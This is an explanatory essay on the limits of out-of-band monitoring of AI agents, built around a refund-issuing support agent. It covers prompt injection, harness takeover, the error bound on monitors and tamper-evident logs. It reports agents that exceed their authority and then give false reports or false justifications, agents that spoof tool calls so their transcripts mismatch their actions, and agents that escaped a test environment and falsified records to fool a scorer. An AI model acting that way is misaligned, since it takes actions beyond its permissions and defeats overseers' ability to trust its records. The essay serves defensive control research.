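# Why monitoring an AI agent from outside its execution path can fail once the agent is compromised

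## What is an out-of-band monitor, and when is an agent compromised?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and then choosing the next action. Companies now give agents access to code, customer records, email and money, and many monitor what the agents do. Commonly, a second program, often also a language model, reads a copy of the agent's activity and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The agent does not wait for this monitor, so monitoring barely slows the agent, and a fault in the monitor does not stop it.

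Critics of out-of-band monitoring argue that it guarantees nothing once the agent has turned against its operator, whether an outsider hijacked it or the model went astray by itself, because the monitor sees only what reaches it and flags an action only after it has happened. The argument comes from computer security, and its strength depends largely on what "outside" and "compromised" mean. Researchers who write about agents use both words in conflicting ways.

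### One turn of the loop

Suppose an online shop has a customer-support agent that can read tickets, look up accounts, send email and issue refunds. A customer writes that the shop charged her $40 twice for one order.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a support agent works the same way. The software around the model, known as the harness, assembles a prompt from the operator's instructions, a list of the available tools and the customer's ticket, and sends it to the model. The model returns text, which is either a closing message or a request for a tool call, meaning an action outside the model. Here, the first request is to look up the account. The model cannot access the account database directly, so the harness carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The result shows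 two identical charges, and the model returns a request for a refund. The harness passes this request to the payment service, which refunds $40. One more call sends an email, and a closing message ends the turn. A single turn can include hundreds of calls (Bolin, 2026), so it should not be assumed that a person is reading them as they happen.

The execution path is the chain of components between the model's request and its effect. For the refund, the chain runs from the harness through a network connection to the payment service. An in-path check sits somewhere on this chain, so no money moves without its approval. For example, the harness could ask for approval before it sends the request, a gateway could stand in front of the payment service, or the payment service could refuse refunds above a limit.

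An out-of-band monitor runs outside the agent's execution path. The harness logs each tool call and its result, and the monitor reads the log seconds or hours later. By then, an action such as a refund has already gone through. The monitor's record is whatever data it reads, such as transcripts, the model's reasoning text, tool logs, system events or network traffic.

A quick way to tell the two apart is to imagine switching the device off. If refunds stop, it was in the path. If refunds carry on as before and the only change is that alerts no longer arrive, it was out of band. (Some checks let everything through when they break. On the day they break, they belong with the monitors.)

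Even in a healthy system, the record of an action is separate from its effect. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Likewise, the shop's log might show one refund of $40 and a polite email, but a monitor that reads only the log can't check whether the payment service's ledger shows the same refund.

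### Older names for the same arrangement

Network engineers drew this distinction long before language models existed. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), from the US standards agency NIST, describes two ways to deploy a sensor that looks for attacks. Traffic must pass through an inline sensor, as it does through a firewall, and the main reason to choose one is that it can block traffic. A passive sensor sits outside the traffic's path and receives a copy, for instance from a cable tap or a mirroring port on a switch.

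According to the guide, a passive sensor typically has no reliable way to stop traffic from reaching its destination. It can sometimes inject packets to disrupt a connection, but this generally works less well than blocking inline. The guide therefore recommends inline sensors for organisations that want prevention and allows passive ones for the rest. The advice is old, but nothing has replaced it. NIST published a draft revision in 2012 and later retired it unfinished.

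An out-of-band monitor is a passive sensor for agents. It often relies on logs from the agent's harness, which is part of the system that may be compromised. This makes it less reliable than a network tap, which copies traffic from the cable independently of the computers at either end.

AI safety papers use other terms for out-of-band monitoring. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, uses "offline" for monitoring that reviews actions after the agent has executed them. At the companies it describes, AI monitors read transcripts of internal agents and flag suspicious activity, and human reviewers decide how to respond. *Async control*, by Stickland, Michelfeit and colleagues, calls after-the-fact review "asynchronous", in contrast to synchronous monitoring, which makes the agent wait. "Offline" and "asynchronous" describe when the monitor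 works, while "passive" and "out-of-band" describe where it sits. In practice the terms cover much the same systems, because a monitor outside the execution path cannot hold actions back and can only report on them.

A monitor can act late and still be in the agent's execution path. *Kairos* (2026), a design for enforcing security rules on agents, lets its monitor act some time after the agent proposes an effect, as long as it acts before the effect becomes irreversible. The monitor is in the path because every effect must still reach it, and it can withhold the effect. A monitor can also be in the path while working from logged traces, as an out-of-band monitor would. The framework in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reads such traces, but it uses rules to pick out pending actions for a language model to inspect, and it blocks the pending action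 if the model flags the agent. It is therefore a check in the path for the actions it picks out.

### Two meanings of "out-of-band"

Several papers from 2026 use "out-of-band" for systems that every action must pass through, which is nearly the opposite of the meaning above. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, which check an agent's tool calls against fixed rules before the calls take effect. The "band" here is the stream of text that the model reads. A defence inside that band, such as training the model to refuse bad instructions, shares a channel with the attacker's words. The paper compares this to early telephone networks, which carried control tones on the voice channel, where callers could forge them, until the industry moved the signalling elsewhere.

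Engineers at the data company Redpanda use "out-of-band" in the same way. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) presents "Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement", a boundary between the agent and its tools. The boundary receives each proposed call before the call takes effect, and can deny it, narrow it or hold it for a decision made elsewhere. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues, 2026) describes channels for policy and identity that the agent can neither read nor write. In its demonstration, one agent recommends a trade, and the infrastructure compares the order's value with a dollar threshold. Orders below the threshold go on to execution, and larger ones wait for a person.

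Under the definitions above, all of these are in-path checks. The trade does not happen until something outside the model lets it through.

*ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in its passive sense. Its monitor is a set of radio receivers near the computer that pick up electromagnetic emissions from the processor and memory. Software infers from the signal what kind of task the agent is running. The agent's actions don't pass through the receivers, so the monitor can raise an alarm but cannot stop an action.

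This confusion can mislead buyers. Someone who reads that out-of-band defences did well against prompt injection may conclude that a log-reading monitor will do well too, when the tests were of a gate. Some products combine the two. The platform that Akidau and colleagues describe gates actions and records transcripts for later audit, but only the gate can stop an action. According to security theory, a check in the execution path is sound only if the system always invokes it, nobody can tamper with it and it is small enough to verify.

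### Three kinds of compromise

An agent is compromised when it, or the software it runs on, acts against its operator's intent, whatever the cause. The US standards agency NIST uses the term more narrowly. In a January 2026 request for information (Federal Register, 2026), it listed the risks from attacks on models through hostile data, models with deliberate backdoors, and "uncompromised models" that pursue misaligned objectives or satisfy the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. In announcing the request, NIST set aside ordinary software flaws, such as weak authentication, as a problem that agents share with other programs.

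Sorting compromises by cause helps an agency decide which defences to study, but for someone deciding whether to believe a monitor, the cause matters less than what the agent can reach. Millstone and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own boundary. They treat the agent as untrusted whether the trouble comes from an attack, a model failure or the ordinary pursuit of a task, and their guarantees do not depend on telling these causes apart.

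Suppose the shop receives a second ticket, this time about a late parcel, that also contains text addressed to the model, asking for things the operator never authorised. If the model follows that text as though the operator had written it, the shop has suffered a prompt injection. Narisetty and colleagues list support tickets, web pages and PDFs among the texts that an agent must read but does not control. They also point out that prompt injection is worse for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent can leak a record or transfer money, while a chatbot would only produce a bad sentence.

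The shop could lose control of its agent in other ways as well.

| Kind of compromise | What has gone wrong | What comes within reach | At the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The model follows instructions planted in text it reads | Every tool call the agent may make, and all the text the model writes, including its reasoning | The agent emails one customer's details to another |
| Unprompted overstepping | The model exceeds its task with no outside attacker | The same tools and text, with no planted instruction for anyone to find | The agent grants refunds it has no authority to grant, because refunds close tickets |
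| Takeover of the harness, host or credential | Someone or something else controls the software or keys around the model | The log itself, or a way to act without passing through the harness | Refunds go out that appear nowhere in the log |

For a monitor, the most important difference is between the last row and the rows above it. An injected or overstepping model can choose bad actions and write misleading explanations for them, but as long as its tools give it no access to the harness, the harness still logs the calls as they happened, and a monitor can find the emailed details in the log. If an intruder takes over the harness, the intruder controls what the log contains. With a stolen credential, such as the key to the payment service, an intruder can call the service directly from another machine, and the shop's harness doesn't log those calls because they never pass through it.

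Takeovers also differ in how much of the system the intruder controls. *Agent-Warden* (2026) is a monitor that tracks an agent's processes and files from inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Its threat model treats the agent's own software as untrusted and assumes that the kernel is sound, at least initially. This covers a hijacked harness but not an intruder with full control of the machine, who could forge the kernel's records or blind the sensors. Gan and colleagues used radio receivers for this reason. A monitor further removed from the agent's software produces a more independent record, but usually a less informative one. A harness log can give the amount and recipient of a refund, while a radio signal gives at best the type of task.

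An agent can also move from the upper rows to the last one. This would be hard for the support agent, with its four narrow tools, but much easier for a coding agent that can run commands on the machine that hosts its own harness. An agent can do this without an outside attacker. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes one of the 2026 incidents, in which agents learned to spoof their tool calls, so that the transcripts no longer matched what they had done.

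### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the case against relying on an out-of-band monitor is short.

1. The monitor's verdict depends on a record.
2. A compromise can affect that record, by changing what it contains or by keeping events out of it.
3. The agent's action does not wait for the verdict.
4. So, once the agent is compromised, the monitor guarantees neither detection nor prevention.

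The first premise is nearly true by definition. It holds even for Gan and colleagues' radio receivers, which record a signal. Gan and colleagues concede that an intruder who controls the machine could shape its workload to make tasks harder to tell apart.

The first two premises together imply that detection cannot be guaranteed. If two runs of the support agent, one honest and one in which it pays a stranger, leave the same record, the monitor receives identical input from both. It has no basis for treating them differently, so it will flag either both or neither. A more sophisticated monitor would do no better, because the difference between the runs is missing from its data. Guaranteeing detection would therefore require assurance that no harmful run open to the agent can leave an innocent-looking record.

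The most disputable part of the argument is how often a compromised agent can arrange such a match, which depends on who writes the record. Akidau and colleagues describe the worst case, an agent that reports its own actions and so can omit, invent or alter them. At the other extreme, *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* assumes that attackers may influence the agent's inputs, reasoning and actions but cannot delete or modify recorded events. Under that assumption, the second premise holds only in a weak form, because the agent can still give misleading reasons or choose harmful actions that look like routine work, but it cannot hide that it acted. A monitor with such a record is much harder to fool, and anyone who sells one should have to show that the assumption holds.

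The third premise is sufficient on its own. Even if the monitor has perfect judgement and is working from a perfect record, the first wrongful refund goes out before the alert arrives. The alert may well prevent a second one, but how much that helps depends on how quickly somebody acts and whether the agent needed a second action at all.

If a compromised agent can bypass a monitor, the monitor offers no guarantee, but it will not necessarily fail every time, or even most of the time. Many injected agents will leave visible evidence, since the person who planted the text may know nothing about the monitor, and a model that oversteps may not try to hide it. Narisetty and colleagues make the same distinction about the defences they criticise, which work inside the model's text channel. They argue that the structure of these defences prevents them from offering a guarantee, but reject the stronger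 claim that they always fail.

They also report figures showing that a defence that usually works can still fail against repeated attempts. In tests on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken, injections aimed at the model in coding work succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. These tests measured the model's own resistance, without a monitor, but persistence helps an attacker against a monitor too. If the shop's monitor missed one malicious ticket in twenty, someone who filed a hundred could expect about five to get past it. The shop could absorb five wrongful refunds of $40, but five emails full of customers' account details would be more serious because it couldn't recall them.

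## What can the monitor see, and who decides that?

So far the shop's monitor has read only the harness log. It could also read the model's text, the log of a gateway in front of the tools, operating-system events, network traffic or the payment service's ledger. Whether it catches a fraudulent refund depends on whether the compromise reaches the system that writes the record it reads, and on whether that record contains the fact that makes the refund wrong.

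### Who writes each record

The easiest record to collect is the model's own text: its messages, its closing report and, if the operator can see it, its reasoning. Because the model writes this text, a hijacked or overstepping model can make it misleading. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) tested open-weight models on mock office tasks in which a single fact, such as a line of policy, decided whether the agent had authority to act. Agents sometimes acted without authority and then asked for permission as though they had not yet acted. When the simulated approver refused, they reported that they had been unable to finish the task. The approver saw a routine request, and only the environment's log showed that the action had already gone through. In 1,081 violations by agents that had already read the deciding fact, the report was false 70% of the time if the agent had asked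 for permission afterwards and 8% if it had not.

An agent's reasoning text can reveal what its report hides. In one run reproduced by Fayyazi and colleagues, an agent deploys software with a colleague's personal key, calls this a violation in its reasoning, and then reports that the deployment cannot go ahead. But when the researchers pressed agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning, a language model reading that reasoning ranked an upcoming false report as more suspicious than an honest one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that read the model's internal activations managed 88%. Activations are not written for a reader, but a company that rents its model from a provider cannot record them.

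The harness log is better evidence of what the agent did, provided that the agent's tools cannot alter it, which is harder to ensure for coding agents. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with operating systems, mechanism by mechanism, and tested three command-line coding agents. An operating system's kernel writes the audit trail, whereas each of these agents writes its own transcript to files that its tools can modify, so the log's reliability depends on the permissions on those files.

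A harness log also doesn't record what a tool does while it runs. If the agent runs a script, the log contains the command and whatever the script printed, but not the files the script opened or the machines it contacted. *Kairos* likewise criticizes tool-layer monitors for covering only the actions an agent declares.

A tool gateway is a server that stands between the agent and its tools and keeps its own log. In the platform that Akidau and colleagues describe, the gateway uses the agent's credential to identify the client it is acting for, so the agent can't switch clients by naming a different one. The gateway's log survives a takeover of the harness, as long as the harness has no other route to the tools. An intruder with a key that works directly on the payment service can bypass the gateway, which then doesn't log those calls. Akidau and colleagues exclude compromised platform operators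 and policies that give the agent too much authority from their threat model.

Beneath the harness, the operating system's kernel can report each program started, file opened and connection made, including those inside a script. An intruder has to control the kernel to falsify these events. However, the events don't record why the agent acted, and a monitor can fail to connect them to the agent. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) follows the agent's process and every process that descends from it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can schedule a job to run an hour later, when the system's scheduler starts it in a process that doesn't descend from the agent. The agent may have exited by then. Their tool labels each file the agent writes with the model exchange that led to it, and a process that later opens the file inherits the label. In a test,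 this traced the delayed job back to its origin. The evidence is thin, though, because the evaluation consists of two case studies and doesn't measure how often labels spread too far or fail to spread.

An intruder on the agent's machine can't reach a network tap's copy of the traffic, but if the connection is encrypted, the tap records each message's destination, timing and size, but not its content. To read the content, the operator has to decrypt traffic at a proxy or capture it on the agent's machine before encryption, as Zheng and colleagues do. Capturing it on the machine gives up much of the independence that makes a tap useful. A tap also misses anything that stays on the machine, and anything an intruder does from elsewhere with a stolen key.

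The remaining source is the service that carries out the action. The payment service has to record refunds to move the money, so its ledger includes refunds that the harness never logged. The model or an intruder in the harness can alter the ledger only by making more transactions. To change it any other way, an intruder would have to compromise the payment service itself or an account that administers it. But the ledger holds amounts, accounts and times, not the customer's ticket, so a monitor can't tell from it why anyone made a refund.

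### Visibility against isolation

Intrusion detection had the same problem long before AI agents. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) distinguishes two ways to defeat a detector. An attacker can evade it by disguising malicious activity as normal, or attack it by tampering with the detector or something it relies on.

Making an intrusion detector harder to evade tends to make it easier to tamper with, and vice versa. A detector installed on the host can inspect processes, files and logs, so an intruder has trouble hiding from it. But an intruder who takes over the host usually gets control of the detector too, and can blind it or make it send false reports. A detector on the network keeps working after the host is compromised, but it must infer from traffic what happened on the host, and an attacker can shape the traffic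 to make that harder.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum moved the detector into a virtual machine monitor, a thin layer of software that runs an entire operating system as its guest. From there, the detector could read all of the guest's memory, but the guest could not access the detector. They built a prototype, Livewire, and used it to detect real attacks. Their security argument depends on the layer being small enough to implement correctly, and they cite examples of around 30,000 lines of code. They concede that an intruder who alters the guest's kernel can mislead the detector about the state of the machine, and they treat everything it reads from the guest as potentially false.

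Most of an agent's records fit this trade-off between information and protection. The model's text reveals the most about purpose but is the least protected. A network tap is among the best protected records, though it shows little about why the agent acted. The payment ledger is an exception because it is isolated from the agent and still records refunds exactly. The payment service issues the refunds itself, so it doesn't have to infer them from messages, as a network detector does.

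### The semantic gap

Reading all of a machine's memory is not enough to tell what the machine is doing. Security policies concern files and processes, but a virtual machine monitor has direct access only to memory contents and hardware operations. Researchers call this mismatch the semantic gap. *SoK*, a 2014 survey of such monitors by Jain, Baig and colleagues, illustrates it with the simple task of listing the programs running on a guest. The monitor must find the right regions of memory, interpret the raw bytes as process records and follow the links from each record to the next. If malicious software keeps its own process out of those linked records, the monitor produces a list that looks complete but omits that process.

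Jain and colleagues concluded that the semantic gap had become two problems. The engineering problem is to reconstruct meaning from low-level data, and researchers had made great progress on it. The security problem is to do this when the monitored system may be supplying false data. Every existing solution relied on the assumption that the guest operating system was benign, even though monitors are usually installed because it might not be.

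With agents, some of the gap remains even after the monitor has reconstructed every file and process. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that reads a malicious web page while tidying up some code and inserts a backdoor. A monitor of tool calls sees a successful call to run a script, and a monitor of system events sees a shell process writing to a file. Either record could equally come from honest work. The change is malicious because it goes against the user's instructions, which exist only as text in the model's prompt.

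Their tool therefore joins the two records. It captures the text that passes between the agent and the model, links it to system events by timing, process ancestry and matching names, and gives the combined trace to a second language model. In one test, an agent compromised by prompt injection sent a password file to an outside server. The tool condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. The combined trace improves on either record alone, but it reintroduces the security problem that Jain and colleagues identified, because part of the captured text is the model's own explanation, and a compromised model can write a convincing one. The user's original request is more reliable, and a monitor should give it more weight than anything the agent wrote about it.

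### Identical records and the error bound

A monitor cannot distinguish between runs that leave it the same record. Let *h* be everything that happened in a run, and let φ(*h*) be the record of it that reaches the monitor. Any monitor, however capable, raises an alarm with a probability that depends only on φ(*h*). If a harmful run *h*₁ and a harmless run *h*₀ leave the same record, so that φ(*h*₁) = φ(*h*₀), the monitor is equally likely to raise an alarm for both.

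Fayyazi and colleagues built their tasks in matched pairs that are identical until the agent observes the deciding fact. They prove that no monitor of the agent's context can beat chance before that point. This holds even for a monitor that reads the model's activations, because the activations are computed from text that is the same in both versions. Their monitors scored between 0.48 and 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

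Real logs vary in timing and wording, so exact matches matter less than how often harmful and harmless runs produce similar records. Write P₀ for the probability distribution of records from harmless runs and P₁ for the distribution from harmful ones. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to any one set of records:

TV(P₀, P₁) = max over all sets A of |P₁(A) − P₀(A)|

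The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no record could have come from both. Now let A be the set of records on which the monitor raises an alarm. Its false-alarm rate is P₀(A) and its miss rate is 1 − P₁(A), so

false-alarm rate + miss rate = 1 − [P₁(A) − P₀(A)] ≥ 1 − TV(P₀, P₁)

because the difference in brackets cannot exceed the distance. Adding randomness to the monitor does not help, since a random monitor only averages over such sets. The inequality is a textbook result, and Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, note that it covers everything the monitor receives, including any stored examples of normal behaviour.

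Suppose the distance is 0.3 and the shop will tolerate alarms on 1% of honest refunds. The monitor must then miss at least 69% of fraudulent refunds. Out of 10,000 honest refunds and ten fraudulent ones, it would flag about 100 of the honest ones and catch at most about three of the fraudulent ones.

That is the best case, in which some oddity appears in 1% of honest records and 31% of fraudulent ones. If the oddity appeared in 5% of honest records and 35% of fraudulent ones, the distance would still be 0.3. But the monitor would have to ignore four out of five odd records to keep false alarms at 1%, and it would miss 93% of the frauds.

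Monitors can also do much worse than the bound. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked nine language models whether a reply to one customer had leaked another customer's data. When both customers' values came from the same pool by a coin toss, the distance was zero and the models scored at chance, as they had to. When the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, the distance was 1 and a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9%. Telling them what to check closed 61% of that shortfall but made no difference when the distance was zero. Current models are well ahead of the strongest ones tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and might do better when the leaked value is of the wrong type, but no future model will beat chance when the distance is zero.

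The bound takes P₁ as given, but an attacker who wants the shop's money can influence it by choosing the method whose records look most like honest work. A guarantee would therefore have to hold at the smallest distance any worthwhile fraud can achieve. The monitor's owner chooses which records to collect, and the attacker then chooses how to appear in them. An attacker can reword an explanation or skip an account lookup, but can't take a refund through the payment service without leaving an entry in the ledger.

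### Which record would expose a bad refund?

A refund can be wrong in several ways, and no single record exposes all of them. The first fraud in the table is a $40 refund for a "double charge" that the customer paid only once. In the second, an intruder uses a stolen key on another machine to request a refund. In the third, the shop lets the agent decide whether to grant small refunds for damaged goods, and a compromised agent grants one to an accomplice whose goods were undamaged.

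| Record | Charge paid only once | Stolen key | Discretionary refund to an accomplice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own text | No, if the model claims there were two charges | No trace | No |
| Harness log | Yes, if the agent looked up the account and the harness is intact | No trace | No |
| Gateway log | Yes, if the lookup went through the gateway | No trace, if the key bypasses the gateway | No |
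| Operating-system events | No, only a connection | No trace | No |
| Network traffic | No, only an encrypted connection | No trace on the shop's network | No |
| Payment ledger | Yes, because it lists one charge | Yes, when compared with the harness or gateway log | Not from one refund, perhaps from a run of them |

Fayyazi and colleagues found a case like the first in logs from τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 Anthropic model, told an airline customer that a three-day-old booking fell within the last 24 hours. It then cancelled the booking and refunded $490, which the airline's policy did not allow. Anyone who read only its message would have thought it had applied the 24-hour rule correctly. A monitor with the policy and the booking record, which the agent had retrieved two steps earlier, could have caught the error by comparing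 the booking date with the current date.

The same pattern appeared across four older models, where a false justification preceded 26% of 227 forbidden changes to customers' bookings and accounts, and none of the 667 permitted ones. After correcting for cases their method missed, Fayyazi and colleagues estimate that about 40% of violations followed a false justification. A monitor that compared the agent's statements with the data it had retrieved could have detected those justifications, but by the same estimate most violations had none.

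### What independent records add

Giving the monitor another record can increase the distance a great deal and can never reduce it, because the monitor can ignore the record. In the stolen-key example, the harness log for the day contains 40 ordinary refunds, and the ledger contains 41. Neither looks unusual by itself, but comparing them reveals a refund that the agent never requested. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) covers a similar situation, in which attackers split a backdoor into fragments across several cooperating agents. It proves the error bound for monitors that receive one fragment at a time, and notes that the bound does not limit a monitor that receives the assembled whole.

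Experiments by Cao and colleagues suggest that monitors can catch many more failures by checking more of the information already recorded. They had coding agents write programs to play an arcade game, along with checks to report when a program had stopped working. After a change in the game's rules, the checks missed 52% of the failures. Without changing the programs, the researchers added checks on further relationships in the execution records, and misses fell to about 4%, even when they picked 32 relationships at random. The original checks had not examined this evidence, although it was already in the records. However, these failures were accidental. A deliberate attacker could try to keep the statistics normal, so a similar gain against one is far from assured.

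The shop can therefore considerably weaken the argument's second premise. If the gateway and the payment service each send their records straight to the monitor, a compromised model or harness can no longer hide that a refund happened, and inventing a double charge becomes much harder. The records must reach the monitor independently, because if the harness collects and forwards the ledger entries, a single takeover can falsify both sides of the comparison.

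None of this can show whether the discretionary refund was justified. The records accurately show that a customer reported damaged goods and that the agent refunded $40 within its authority, but the answer depends on the condition of the goods, which none of the shop's systems recorded. *Kairos* has a similar limit. Its boundary records every effect the agent has on the outside world, but it does not guarantee that an unauthorised effect will be recognised if the agent deliberately transforms data to hide where it came from. It also does not cover harm done purely through the agent's reply, such as false advice to a customer.

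Sometimes the evidence a monitor needs appears only after the agent has acted. In an example from *Kairos*, an agent setting up a code project follows a guide that tells it to install a small program that runs whenever someone saves a new version. Legitimate guides include the same step, so the monitor has almost no evidence of an attack at that point. The attack becomes visible only when the program runs and tries to send out a private key. A monitor that waits until then has much better evidence, but if it is outside the execution path, the key may already have been sent.

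## Can the record be trusted after the compromise?

Suppose the shop learns on Friday that an intruder took over the agent's harness at some point that week. Investigators want to know which refunds were fraudulent and which customers' details the agent emailed out. They can rely on the harness log's 600 entries to find out only if no entry has been altered since the harness wrote it, none is missing, and each matches the refund or email that actually happened. Cryptography can expose altered and missing entries, at least among those the harness wrote before the takeover, but it cannot ensure that an entry was true when the harness wrote it.

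### Forward integrity

The usual way to protect a record is a message authentication code, or MAC, a short tag that software computes from the record and a secret key. Only someone with the key can check a tag or produce a valid one. But the harness needs the key to write its log, so an intruder who takes over the harness on Thursday gets the key and can rewrite Monday's entries with valid tags.

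Forward integrity fixes this by changing the key after every entry and destroying the old one. Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, give the theory, which they had begun to apply to audit logs in 1997. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, published a similar design in 1998, and a journal article followed, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). Their scheme relies on a one-way hash, *H*, a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Leaving out the encryption, it works like this:

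1. Before the first entry, the harness and a trusted machine elsewhere agree on a secret key, *A*₁. The trusted machine keeps it.
2. For entry *j*, with content *D*ⱼ, the harness computes *Y*ⱼ = *H*(*Y*ⱼ₋₁, *D*ⱼ). Each *Y* therefore depends on every entry so far.
3. The harness computes the tag *Z*ⱼ = MAC(*A*ⱼ, *Y*ⱼ) and stores it with the entry.
4. It computes the next key, *A*ⱼ₊₁ = *H*(*A*ⱼ), and erases *A*ⱼ.

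To check the log, the trusted machine starts from *A*₁, hashes forward to recover each key, and recomputes each tag. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt every entry under a key derived from *A*ⱼ, so an intruder cannot read old entries either. This would be useful for a log that contains customers' addresses.

Suppose the intruder takes over just after the harness has finished entry 499. The only key left in memory is *A*₅₀₀. Hashing it gives *A*₅₀₁ and all later keys, so the intruder can write anything in entries 500 to 600 and tag it correctly. Recovering *A*₄₉₉ would mean reversing the hash. If the intruder edits entry 320, in which the agent emailed one customer's details to another, the tag no longer fits. The trusted machine hashes *A*₁ 319 times to obtain *A*₃₂₀, recomputes the tag and finds the mismatch. (An intruder who arrives a moment earlier, before the harness has erased *A*₄₉₉,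 can forge entry 499 as well.)

The trusted machine has to check every tag, though, not only the newest. Schneier and Kelsey reasoned that a valid tag on the latest *Y* authenticates all the entries before it. Ma and Tsudik pointed out in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008) that this fails after a takeover, because an intruder with the current key can put a valid tag on the end of an altered chain. Tags 320 to 499 would be wrong, but anyone who checked only tag 600 would accept the log.

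The protection needs very little storage. Ma and Tsudik put the overhead at a minimum of 512 bits per entry, which they considered too much for an implanted medical device. For an agent that makes a thousand tool calls, that minimum comes to 64 kilobytes.

### A log that ends too early

Removing an entry from the middle of the log breaks the chain, but removing entries from the end does not. If entries 480 to 499 record the break-in and the intruder deletes everything from 480 onwards, a valid log of 479 entries remains. The trusted machine cannot distinguish it from a log that never had more than 479 entries. Ma and Tsudik call this truncation and consider it realistic because an intruder most wants to delete the entries made just before the break-in.

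The intruder cannot resume the log at entry 480, since that would require *A*₄₈₀. The log must therefore either stop at entry 479 or skip to entry 500, which reveals the gap. A log that stops raises suspicion only if someone was expecting another entry. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, every finished log ends with a closing entry, which the intruder cannot forge at position 480. A missing closing entry is therefore evidence of tampering once the log is due to close, but an agent that runs all week keeps its log open, and until then the absence of a closing entry is normal.

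The trusted machine therefore needs a recent copy of the log, or at least its current length, or a regular signal that the harness is still running. If the harness writes an entry every minute, even when nothing has happened, five minutes without an entry indicates a fault or an attack. Ma and Tsudik objected that logging at a fixed rate wastes resources on machines whose events come irregularly. The waste matters on a small sensor, but one more line a minute adds little to the work of a harness that already logs every tool call.

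Their own solution folded each new tag into a single running tag and discarded the separate ones. An intruder cannot subtract the last twenty contributions from the running tag, so a shortened log fails the check. In the basic version, a failed check doesn't reveal which entry is wrong, and an intruder with an older running tag could still cut the log back to that point.

None of these methods prevents deletion. As Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge, cryptography can only reveal it, and only once the logging machine next communicates with the trusted one. Preventing deletion requires hardware that cannot erase what it has written, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They cite Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

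### False entries with valid tags

From entry 500 onwards, the harness writes whatever the intruder wants, with a valid tag on every entry. Kelsey conceded in an email, quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

This limits the guarantee for earlier entries too. The investigators don't know that the takeover came at entry 500, and they may not be able to tell from the log. An intruder who leaves the old entries alone and adds plausible new ones produces a log that passes every check. Schneier and Kelsey call this the primary limitation of their work. They add that a sufficiently sneaky attacker might log a phony attack hours after the real one, and the investigators would then trust several hours of forged entries. Forward integrity guarantees the entries from before the takeover,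 but the investigators have to date the takeover from other evidence to know which entries those are.

A hijacked model can also put false statements in the log without taking over the harness. If it writes that a customer paid twice, the harness gives the statement a valid tag, which proves only that the model wrote it. Storing the model's comments separately from the calls and results that the harness handled would help prevent readers from taking a valid tag as proof that a comment is true.

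### The disputed transcripts from OpenAI

An entry can be unaltered but untrue, which may explain why two accounts of the same incident seem to contradict each other. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated and also gave access to researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

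METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, roughly 7%. In each falsified call, the transcript lists one command but a different one ran, so the recorded output did not come from the recorded command. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test. The agents' reasoning showed that they hoped to fool an automated scorer that they believed would check their transcripts for cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check.

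Nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had used an unauthorised message board, where the method of falsification circulated. The 7% therefore can't be applied to all of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. For the agents in the sample, the figure is probably too low. METR counted the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, and the model missed several falsifications that the researchers came across. The researchers also could not rule out subtler ones, which would by design have been harder to find.

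OpenAI's technical report is more reassuring. It says that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, but that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The statement appears in a discussion of cheating during training and evaluation, for which OpenAI reviewed models' reasoning, actions and outputs afterward. OpenAI does not say how many attempts it observed or describe the logs.

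Both accounts could be right if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a log recorded where the agents could not influence it, while METR received a different log. This is less likely if, as METR guesses, a scorer checking for cheating would have read transcripts like the ones METR received.

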